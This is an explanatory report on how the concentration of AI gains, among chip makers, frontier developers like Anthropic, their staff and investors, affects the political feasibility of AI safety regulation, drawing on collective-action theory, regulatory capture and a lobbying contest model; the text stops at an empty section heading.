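# How the distribution of AI gains affects the political feasibility of safety regulation

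## The question and the two opposing predictions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is making some companies, their investors and their employees very rich, while the harms it may cause, from lost jobs to serious accidents and misuse, would fall on many more people. This uneven distribution affects whether governments can pass AI safety laws, and it may do so in two opposite ways. Concentrated profits give AI companies the money and a strong reason to fight safety rules, but they also give everyone else a reason to demand such rules. Economists and political scientists argued over the same problem for railways, airlines and polluting factories long before AI, and their theories lead to contradictory predictions about what will happen now.

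*AI gains* are the profits, share values, wages, tax revenue and cheaper or better services that AI produces. *Safety regulation* means binding rules meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, such as requirements for testing, incident reporting, audits or licences, or limits on which models a company may release. These rules mainly apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable models. *Political feasibility* is the chance that legislators will propose and pass a rule, that officials will enforce it and that later governments will keep it, given who supports and opposes it. The term does not cover whether the rule is a good idea.

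Feasibility therefore has four stages, and concentrated gains may affect each one differently. Proposing a bill takes a legislator little effort. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a tracker that lists more than 150 federal AI bills from a single two-year Congress. Passing a bill is much harder, at least in the United States, where it needs the approval of both chambers and normally the President's signature. Enforcement depends on what happens after the public stops watching. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist R. Shep Melnick, summarises a 1955 book by Marver Bernstein, who thought that most regulatory laws result from brief bursts of public agitation. When attention fades, he argued, the commissioners who enforce the law lose their allies, begin to avoid conflict and eventually give way to the companies they oversee.

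The hurdles that help a company stop a safety law may also make it harder for the company to repeal one that has passed. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975), pointed out that a major change to an existing agency is in effect a new law. It has to clear the same hurdles as the original, and the agency and its beneficiaries now defend what they have. Wilson was describing the American separation of powers, and thought that agencies would be easier to redirect where authority is more centralised.

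### Why small groups organise and large ones do not

The standard account of business power in politics comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a testing rule would cost each of five frontier developers $1 billion a year and give each of 200 million adults protection worth $50 a year. The benefits would total $10 billion a year, twice the costs. But a developer sure of stopping the rule could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year to do so, while no adult has reason to spend more than $50 a year defending it. Most would spend nothing, because one more letter to a senator hardly changes the outcome and they would get the same protection whether or not they campaigned. Olson called this the free-rider problem.

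The five developers also have a free-rider problem, since each would like the others to pay for the lobbying. But the problem is much milder for them, because each bears a fifth of the total cost and five companies can easily see which of them is not contributing. This is why *concentrated interests* (a large stake held by a few) tend to beat *diffuse interests* (a small stake held by each of many), even when the diffuse interests add up to more.

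Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, thought Olson too pessimistic. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises her objection that people who deal with one another repeatedly, and can talk, cooperate more than Olson's model allows. This is a serious correction for a village but less so for 200 million strangers. If anything, it describes the five developers better than it describes the public.

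### Rules that industries want, and rules they block

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied Olson's reasoning to regulation. A compact group of producers will solve its collective-action problem better than consumers solve theirs, and politicians respond to whoever is organised (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things that an industry may want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products and legal support for fixed prices. He granted that some rules really hurt an industry, but thought them exceptional.

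Voters have little reason to study any one policy, because elections are rare and cover every issue at once. A representative who denies favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more cooperative, and cannot count on support from voters who never heard of the favours. Parties need votes and resources, and industries can supply both. Stigler added that a more concentrated industry can probably put more resources into a campaign for legislation. This claim matters most for AI, but Stigler offered it only as a plausible conjecture.

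Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s American states set weight limits on trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Stigler found that the limits were looser where more farms owned trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks competed with them less) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, which Stigler conceded were "not robust". The studies support the view that organised interests shape the details of rules, but they are far from enough to justify his "as a rule". A later essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

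The economist Sam Peltzman accepted a weaker version of Stigler's claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), even rules that make people safer can favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. The American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, shows a similar pattern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Frey and Presidente, which found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without cutting their sales, and that smaller firms carried a disproportionate share of the burden. The same work observes that companies lobby against costs that appear in their accounts, but nobody lobbies for benefits that don't appear there. This problem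 is acute for safety regulation, because prevented accidents don't appear in anyone's accounts.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public, which can happen without bribery. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that it often works through industry's greater expertise, officials who move between government and companies, and influence over the agenda. Dickinson expects the large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and takes this as one reason to rely on general law and write few AI-specific statutes.

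The theory alone does not support that conclusion. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, argued that if small groups with large stakes can obtain rules that harm the public, they can also block rules that would help it, so the absence of regulation may be a sign of special-interest influence. For AI safety, the power to block rules is probably the more important half of the argument. A frontier developer might welcome a licence that kept out smaller rivals, but it has less reason to welcome a rule that could stop the release of its best product.

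### Wilson's four types of politics

Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple, and in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he sorted regulatory conflicts by who bears the burden and who benefits. The table follows DeLong's summary in *Models of Regulation* (1982) and adds an example of each type.

| | Costs spread over many | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread over many** | Majoritarian politics (Social Security) | Entrepreneurial politics (clean-air laws) |
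| **Benefits go to a few** | Client politics (licensing of occupations) | Interest-group politics (railways against shippers over freight rates) |

Stigler's theory best fits client politics, where the winners are organised and the losers barely notice. At first glance, AI safety rules belong under entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of frontier developers would pay for the tests and audits or lose time on a release, while nearly everyone would benefit a little from a lower chance of disaster.

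This classification is open to dispute. DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows how a rule's costs and benefits will be distributed. Opponents of a safety law can argue that it would make useful services more expensive or slow the whole economy. The costs would then also be diffuse, and the politics would become majoritarian. Much of the public debate over a bill is about which category it belongs in. The university course notes *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* also caution that the typology is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes.

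Laws with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits do pass, but Wilson explained in a 1975 essay why passing them is hard. The regulated party sees a serious threat and fights. Its opponent is a *policy entrepreneur*, a politician or campaigner who takes up the cause and has to appeal to an unorganised majority whose members may expect no direct benefit. Wilson thought the normal barriers might be impossible to overcome without a crisis, a scandal, an extraordinary majority in Congress, an especially vigorous President or support from the media. He counted four waves of American regulation, in 1887–90, 1906–15, the 1930s and the late 1960s, and found some of these conditions in each. The list is persuasive as history but less so as a forecast, since Wilson chose the waves because laws had passed and did not count the scandals that led to no legislation.

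Melnick explains how the entrepreneurs do this. American environmental groups grew and Congress kept passing strict pollution laws, although by Olson's logic the groups should hardly exist and the laws should not have passed. Members gave small sums because they believed in the cause, and foundations gave large ones. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader showed that a campaigner could succeed without organising consumers, by labelling votes in Congress as pro- or anti-consumer and letting journalists and rival candidates spread the label. Party competition also helped. In 1970 President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent at the next election, competed to offer the stronger policy on clean air.

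Melnick writes that campaigners can mobilise an inattentive public most easily when they can promise benefits to many people and say that outsiders or the very rich will pay. In the campaign against smog, the car industry filled the role of payer. A small group of visibly wealthy AI companies would fit that role at least as well, so the concentration of gains that pays for the industry's lobbying may also give supporters of regulation their best argument.

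### The predictions in testable form

The *resistance prediction* is that the more concentrated AI gains become, the less feasible safety regulation will be. It requires both that larger stakes lead companies to spend more on politics and that this spending changes what legislators or regulators do. Economists have modelled the first of these links formally. Good evidence for the prediction would be a bill that loses votes or provisions after companies with large stakes campaign against it, while comparable bills that threaten no rich company pass. A regulator with strong powers but no budget would also be evidence. High spending alone would not be, because companies can waste money and a legislator who accepts a donation may have already agreed with the donor. If stakes and spending rise and strong safety laws keep passing, the prediction is wrong.

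The *backlash prediction* holds that safety regulation becomes more feasible as AI gains become more concentrated. This is true only if people notice who is getting rich, want safety rules at least partly for that reason, and punish politicians who refuse. *Backlash*, meaning organised or electoral opposition to AI or its makers, can have many causes, so its existence alone is weak evidence for the prediction. A better test is to compare people who are equally worried about AI's dangers but disagree about whether a few companies are taking the gains. If both groups want the same rules, their support comes from fear of those dangers rather than from the distribution of gains. The prediction also fails if anger keeps growing and no binding rule follows. That is a real possibility, since the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue in *Billionaire Backlash* that corporate scandals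 can often rouse the public against big business, but *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, the Niskanen Center's interview with them, describes a mixed record of turning that anger into policy change, especially in the United States.

Both predictions could be right at different stages. Public anger might lead Congress to pass a law within a few months, and the companies might then spend ten years weakening its enforcement, which is roughly what Bernstein described. Counting the laws passed would not capture the weaker enforcement.

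Divisions within the industry complicate the test further. Melnick borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase about coalitions of "Baptists and bootleggers". Both groups want bars closed on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers to remove competition. American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals came to support an international agreement against those chemicals once they saw a profit in it. Melnick thinks the bootleggers are usually junior partners who could not have won alone. Still, a frontier developer may support a safety law because of public pressure, hope of an advantage over rivals or honest concern, and nobody can tell which from the vote count.

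There is little evidence for any of this because governments have passed few laws on frontier AI, and most of the direct evidence is American and recent. A parliamentary country with fewer hurdles to legislation might act in response to a smaller crisis.

### Other remedies for the same anger

Voters who resent AI fortunes could demand several policies other than safety rules. Antitrust law could break up a dominant company, but each of its smaller successors could still release an untested model. A tax on AI profits would move money to the public without changing the models. Limits on data centres may slow the industry down, but a town may refuse one only because of its electricity bills. The politics also differs, because a dispute over a data centre is closer to Wilson's interest-group type, with large stakes for both local residents and the company.

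Carvão and colleagues keep such aims apart when they score AI policies, with separate measures for safety and security, antitrust, industrial policy, national security and civil rights, though one bill may serve several of them. The aim that the anger ends up serving is not settled in advance. In the ECPS interview *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, Culpepper separates anger at political failure from anger at economic unfairness, and says that which of them dominates depends partly on what the parties offer. A party may satisfy people who are angry about unfairness by offering a tax on AI companies, without requiring any safety tests. A poll showing hostility to AI companies, or a county vote against a data centre, is therefore evidence of backlash. It is evidence about safety regulation only if the same people go on to demand rules on testing,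 reporting or release.

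## Who receives the gains from AI

Olson's argument depends on the size of each group's stake, and in AI some stakes run to billions of dollars per person while others are worth less than a restaurant meal. The gains go to the companies that build and supply AI, to their owners and staff, to users, and to governments through growth and taxes. Some of the money is profit that companies have already earned, but much more of it is share value, which reflects the profits investors expect later. A safety rule that delays a product can therefore lower the share price immediately, even though it leaves past profits unchanged.

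### Chip makers earn the profits

The chip designer Nvidia has made the clearest profits from AI. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its net profit was $65.3 billion, which was 56% of sales and about twice the figure of a year earlier. It paid shareholders $28.1 billion that quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

Frontier developers earn far less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. That figure is misleading because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment, according to The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders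 could exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the debt, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for Anthropic, although the lenders gained by the same amount.

The operating loss, which leaves out such adjustments, was $693 million for the half-year. In November the company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It mainly blamed the price of computing power bought at short notice. The third-quarter loss brought its operating loss for the nine months to about $1.3 billion, on revenue of $33 billion. Nvidia's profit in a single quarter was nearly twice that revenue.

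Observers draw opposite conclusions from these accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because $3.9 billion more cash came in than went out during the first half. The investment analyst David Trainer calls its business model "terribly unprofitable". Anthropic's own adjusted figures also show a profit, but they leave out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders and the main way the gains reach staff. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. On a fair reading, Anthropic roughly breaks even, and most of the money it takes in goes straight to its suppliers and staff.

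Fewer comparable figures are available for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2027. Until then, it does not have to publish full accounts, and its valuation reflects one negotiated deal, whereas thousands of investors trade Anthropic's shares every day.

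Amazon and Google, both large cloud companies, gain from Anthropic by selling it computing power and by owning part of it. Their combined stake was worth about $316 billion on 20 November, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They receive cash for the computing power, but the gain on their stake is unrealized until they sell shares.

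### Founders, staff and early investors

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public), more than any previous offering. It sold the shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The banks that ran the sale then bought more shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's share price has swung widely since its IPO. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported a first trade at $111.50 and a high of $114.99 that day. The shares closed that day at $97.17. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) reported that they were below the offer price by 24 November. On 3 December they traded at about $122, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

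Estimates of Anthropic's total value differ even more than estimates of its share price. Quiroz-Gutierrez valued the company at about $1.1 trillion when the shares stood at $85, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. ABC Bourse's figure of nearly $2.2 trillion at $122 a share implies about 18 billion. The larger count probably includes options and other rights to shares not yet issued. Valuations of the company are comparable only if they count the same shares.

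Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion on 20 November and about $29 billion two weeks later. Each has realised much less, roughly $280 million, by selling about 3.4 million shares in the offering. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but the pledge is not legally binding. Together the founders own around 13% of the company, but they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share that pays them nothing, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. An independent trust has the right to elect most of the board.

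Employees hold even more than the founders do. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the November filing lists about 1.8 billion staff options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price, these were worth nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Hill that, excluding founders, the average employee held more than $44 million and 598 employees held at least $100 million.

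The average is a poor measure of what a typical employee holds. Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 staff held more than $10 million, so the median employee probably holds close to $10 million. These are model-based estimates, before tax, and some of the awards may depend on the employee staying at the company. The total from the filing is much more certain than any estimate of how much each employee holds.

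Early investors made large gains too. Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm, turned $435 million into a stake worth about $7 billion. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, about an eighteenth of its value just after the share sale. The gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares in between. The public could buy shares only after most of this rise. A person who paid $111.50 in the first trade was down nearly a quarter by the next afternoon and up about 10% by 3 December.

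These gains are very visible. The investor Steve Rattner calculated that Anthropic's founders and staff were together worth more than the poorest third of Americans, and the comparison spread widely online. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, responded by calling for changes to the tax code, a remedy that involves no safety rules.

### Households and pension savers

Most Americans who gain from AI shares do so through ordinary investments, which are very unequally distributed. In 2025, the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts showed that the richest 10% of households held just under 90% of household-owned shares and mutual funds. The richest 1% held about half, and the poorer half held about 1%.

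Suppose AI adds $1 trillion to the value of these holdings and every household gains in proportion to what it already owns. The United States has roughly 130 million households. Those in the richest tenth would gain about $65,000 each on average, and those in the poorer half about $150. A safety rule that wiped out the whole gain would cost the average household in the poorer half less than many families spend on groceries in a week.

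Pensions spread the gains somewhat more widely than share ownership alone suggests, because the accounts list workplace pension rights separately from shares. In its 2022 survey of household finances, the Federal Reserve found that about 58% of families owned some stock, counting retirement accounts. Who gains depends on the type of pension. In a *defined-contribution* plan, such as an American 401(k), the worker owns an investment account, and its balance rises with the shares in it. Many of these accounts hold index funds, which buy shares in every large company in proportion to its market value and so own a lot of Nvidia. In a *defined-benefit* plan, a formula based on salary and years of service sets the pension. If the fund's AI shares do well, retirees receive the same pension, and the gain goes to the employer or the taxpayer, who can pay less into the fund.

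Many people save through pensions, but few of them could say how much they have gained from AI. The figures on who owns shares are among the more reliable in this field, although the Federal Reserve partly estimates them from a survey it runs only every three years. They cover all American shares, and nobody publishes a similar breakdown for AI companies alone.

### Workers

Losses among workers are harder to measure, since a payroll record shows that a job disappeared but not why. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, began the current debate. It used records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then followed employment in each from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

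Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and there was little sign of them where people use it as an assistant. Pay barely changed. The 13% figure comes from comparisons within the same firm at the same time, so company-wide cuts at struggling technology firms cannot explain it.

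Such a comparison still cannot rule out other causes that affected young programmers in particular. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and software companies were already cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic. Firms cutting costs often start by hiring fewer juniors, with or without AI. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing across the whole American economy. It was changing a little faster than in the early years of the internet, but the trend had begun before ChatGPT appeared, and they found no clear disruption.

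For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. Little of the time saved turned into higher pay, which matters as much for the distribution of gains as the absence of job losses.

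These results conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly studied people who already had jobs, and Gimbel and colleagues studied the whole workforce, so either study could miss a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) compared American firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because of reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young ones. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, though independent researchers using other data found a similar pattern.

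AI has probably made it harder for some young people to enter exposed occupations, but its average effects on jobs and pay still appeared small when these data ended. AI tools have improved considerably since, so the studies are limited evidence of the losses that workers may face next. A slowdown in hiring also attracts less political attention than layoffs. Workers who lose a job know it and may have a union and angry colleagues, while graduates who were never hired usually can't tell whether AI was the reason and have no colleagues to organise with.

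### Users

Users gain when they pay less for a service than it is worth to them. If a small firm would pay $20 to have a contract checked and the price falls from $13 to $1, the firm gains another $12. Firms that value the check at only $5 now gain from buying it too.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $13 today would cost $1 in a year. In Epoch's example, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The example is not typical, because this 750-fold fall is far larger than the average rate implies.

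Users clearly receive some of the saving when AI prices fall, though a 13-fold fall in price does not shrink their bills 13-fold, because many move to newer and more expensive models or use AI much more. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contract discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition forces such cuts, so users might receive less of the saving if there were fewer developers.

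In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure the total benefit of generative AI to American consumers. They asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give it up for a month. The average answer was $98, or about $97 billion a year for roughly 82 million adult users. The estimate may be high, because people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Even half that amount would have been several times what AI companies then earned from American consumers.

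In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century, and that most of the rest went to consumers. AI companies may keep a larger share, since so few can afford to build the best models. But if AI follows the earlier pattern, users will gain the most, which would strengthen the companies' argument that the costs of a safety rule are spread across many people.

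### The groups compared

The judgements about organisation in this table are rough, and apply to the United States.

| Group | Gain or loss | Visibility | Organisation | How solid the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $65.3 billion profit in one quarter | High | Very strong | Solid: published accounts |
| Anthropic | Near break-even; worth over $1 trillion | High | Very strong | Accounts solid; value changes daily |
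| OpenAI | Valued at $852 billion; profit or loss not public | High | Very strong | Weak: one private deal |
| Amazon and Google | $316 billion stake in Anthropic, plus sales of computing | Moderate | Very strong | Stake solid for one day's price |
| Anthropic's founders | About $20 billion each on 20 November, mostly unsold | Very high | Strong: seven people who share control | Share counts solid; value changes daily |
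| Anthropic's staff | Nearly $250 billion in total at the offer price | High | Moderate: one employer, shared interests | Total fairly solid; individual wealth modelled |
| Richest tenth of households | Nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares | Moderate | Moderate, and rarely around AI | Fairly solid, but for all shares |
| Pension savers | Small gains for many people | Low | Weak, though their funds have professional managers | Weak for AI alone |
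| Young workers in exposed jobs | Employment down about 13% relative to less exposed jobs | Low for each person, high in the news | Very weak | Decline well measured; cause disputed |
| Other workers in exposed jobs | Little change so far | Low | Mixed: some have unions | Moderate; data already ageing |
| Users | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year | Low | Weak, except for large business customers | Price falls fairly solid; total value rough |

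## Why larger stakes lead companies to spend more on politics

Olson argued that a few parties with large stakes tend to beat many parties with small ones. Economists have since formalized this argument in *contest models*, in which each side spends money to raise its chance of winning and neither gets the money back. In a simple version, spending depends on the size of the stakes and on who holds them.

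### A contest over one law

Suppose the industry spends X to block a safety law and the law's supporters spend Y to pass it. The chance that the industry blocks the law is X/(X + Y). If the industry spends $3 million and the supporters spend $1 million, the chance is 75%.

The members of each side do not coordinate, so each company decides alone what to spend and counts only its own stake, which is what it would lose if the law passed. One more dollar from the industry raises the chance of blocking the law by Y/(X + Y)². To a company with a stake of V, that dollar is worth V × Y/(X + Y)², and the company keeps spending until this value falls to one dollar. The company with the largest stake reaches that point last. By then, an extra dollar is worth less than a dollar to every company with a smaller stake, so those companies spend nothing and rely on its spending.

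Likewise, if the largest single stake among the supporters is W, the last dollar they spend is worth W × X/(X + Y)². When neither side wants to change its spending, the last dollar each side spends is worth exactly one dollar to it, so V × Y = W × X and X/Y = V/W. The odds of blocking the law therefore equal the largest stake in the industry divided by the largest stake among the supporters, regardless of the total stakes on each side. If p is the chance of blocking, the industry spends W × p² and the supporters spend V × (1 − p)².

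Now suppose that the law would cost five equal firms $10 billion in total and be worth $100 billion to 100 million households. Its benefits are ten times its costs, but each firm has $2 billion at stake and each household only $1,000, so the odds are two million to one that the industry will block it. According to the formulas, the industry spends about $1,000 in total and the households together spend a twentieth of a cent. These sums are not meant literally, but they illustrate that an industry can win without spending much when it faces no organised opposition.

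If all the households could act as one, and the five firms did the same, the chance of blocking the law would fall to 9%. The households would spend about $8.3 billion, or $83 each.

In a more realistic, intermediate case, one organised supporter of the law has $500 million at stake. This supporter might be an insurer that would have to pay for AI accidents, or a campaign that has pooled the stakes of half a million households. The industry then has an 80% chance of blocking the law, and spends $320 million against the supporter's $80 million.

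### Fewer firms with larger stakes

The table shows what happens if the same $10 billion cost falls on fewer firms and the supporter's stake stays at $500 million.

| Number of equal firms | Stake of each | Chance of blocking | Industry spends | Supporter spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $2 billion | 80% | $320 million | $80 million |
| Two | $5 billion | 91% | $413 million | $41 million |
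| One | $10 billion | 95% | $454 million | $23 million |

The industry spends 42% more when one firm bears the whole cost than when five firms share it, because each of the five ignores the losses of the other four. The supporter spends less in the one-firm case because its money is less likely to change the result.

Lobbying need not rise in proportion to AI profits. If each of the five firms had $20 billion to lose instead of $2 billion, the industry would spend $476 million, only about 50% more. It would never spend more than $500 million, the supporter's stake, because spending more against a weak opponent would not be worthwhile. Spending doubles only if the stakes on both sides double, which leaves the odds unchanged.

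The size of the largest stake also matters more than the number of firms. If one firm would lose $6 billion and four others $1 billion each, the chance of blocking is 92%, compared with 80% for five equal firms. If lawmakers compensated the largest firm enough to reduce its stake to $1 billion, the chance would fall to 67%.

Companies can get the benefits of concentration without merging. If all five pay into a trade association in proportion to what each would lose, they behave like a single firm with $10 billion at stake. This is common. In the American energy industry in 2007–08, every company among the top lobbying spenders belonged to at least one trade association (Kang 2015, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*).

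In the simple model, a side that spends one dollar against nothing wins outright, and a company with slightly less at stake than the largest contributes nothing. Kang used a contest model that avoids both of these extreme results. It starts with the chance that Congress would pass a measure if nobody lobbied, and lobbying raises or lowers that chance. Each participant's spending has diminishing returns, so ten companies that spend $1 million each achieve more than one company that spends $10 million. Concentration therefore also has a disadvantage for the industry, because a merger leaves fewer companies lobbying separately.

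### Evidence that stakes drive spending

The most direct test comes from the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse-gas emissions. The House passed it in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated what each listed company expected to gain or lose from the bill by measuring how its share price moved as the odds of passage changed in a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law. They compared these estimates with lobbying records. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports in its summary of an early version of the study that companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying.

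The published version also reports that lobbying by companies that expected to lose was more effective than lobbying by companies that expected to gain, and that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points (EPIC). This matters for safety laws because an emissions cap, like most AI safety rules, falls under Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. The 13-point estimate depends on a contest model and a single bill, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, concludes from the study that giving free emission permits to carefully chosen companies could have improved the bill's chances. The same reasoning applies to compensating the largest firm in the worked example.

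Mergers can help test whether concentration itself affects lobbying. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) followed about 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. It treated companies that would later merge as one unit from the start and compared their combined lobbying before and after the merger. It also held their combined revenue constant, so the results do not simply show that bigger companies lobby more.

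The first method compared merging companies with others over the same period. After an average merger, the combined company spent about $140,000 a year more on lobbying than its parts had spent before. But something else might have led companies both to merge and to lobby more. The second method used the fact that mergers come in waves. A company that earns most of its revenue in an industry caught up in a wave is more likely to merge, whatever its political plans. This method gave a larger increase, about $300,000 a year, perhaps because it mainly captures large companies. Across both methods, the increase was roughly 15% to 35% of merging companies' average spending on lobbying.

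Mergers also led some companies into politics for the first time. The chance of setting up an in-house lobbying team rose by 1.5 percentage points under the first method and by about 7 points under the second. Only 8% of companies in the sample lobbied at the start. Once companies had such a team, they lobbied in 87% of later half-years. The effects were larger when the merging companies were big or came from the same industry. Trade associations in the industry also spent more. The evidence on campaign donations was weaker.

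These results support the link between concentration and spending, but they do not show why it exists. In the 2024 version, Cowgill and colleagues argue that rivals that win a favourable rule compete away part of the profit, while a merged company keeps more of it. In an earlier version (2021), they treated lobbying as a shared good that companies underfund until they merge, which is the mechanism in the contest model. The data fit both explanations, but only the shared-good explanation applies directly to a safety law that companies want to block.

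However, a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani, which Cowgill and colleagues discuss, found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. That study was mainly descriptive, whereas the merger study follows sudden changes within companies and so provides better evidence of cause. A merger could also reduce lobbying if the two companies had been lobbying against each other. The merger study measured only what companies spent, not whether they got what they wanted.

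### Whether money and political power reinforce each other

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that a company with more market power is better able to influence politics and has more need to, because it has more to fear from a government that might take its profits. Zingales calls the danger a "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence, in which companies use money to gain political power and use that power to make more money.

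Much of this influence would not appear in lobbying records. A regulator may hope for a well-paid job later, and only a company that is sure to survive can credibly offer one. Zingales cites a study by Lambert, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement action against banks that lobbied. Most of the other evidence is individual cases, such as when the Federal Trade Commission dropped its investigation of Google even though its staff had found unlawful conduct. These cases were chosen because the companies won, so they don't show how often companies win. The US government later sued Google over its search monopoly and won in 2024. Zingales also describes how American reformers broke an earlier version of the circle, through reforms that ran from the 1907 ban on corporate donations to federal candidates to the New Deal.

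*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021) uses a formal model to suggest that the cycle between market power and political protection may also limit itself. Two firms compete, and a self-interested policymaker can set a minimum technology standard that only the leading firm meets. The leader then has the market to itself and passes some of the profit to the policymaker. At first, a technical lead brings political protection, which makes the lead larger. If the lead grew large enough, the leader could beat its rival without help and would have little reason to keep paying. The policymaker therefore withdraws protection before that happens and lets the rival catch up. The leader foresees this and stops investing just before it would lose protection, leaving customers with a monopoly that no longer improves its products.

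A safety standard that only the richest developer could meet would work much like the standard in this model. The rest of the model fits AI less well. The leading developers have not stopped investing, as Anthropic's spending commitments show. The model also covers only rules that the leader wants. A developer far ahead of its rivals may not need protection from them, but it has more to lose from a rule that delays its next release, so its reason to fight that rule does not weaken.

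### What companies get for their money

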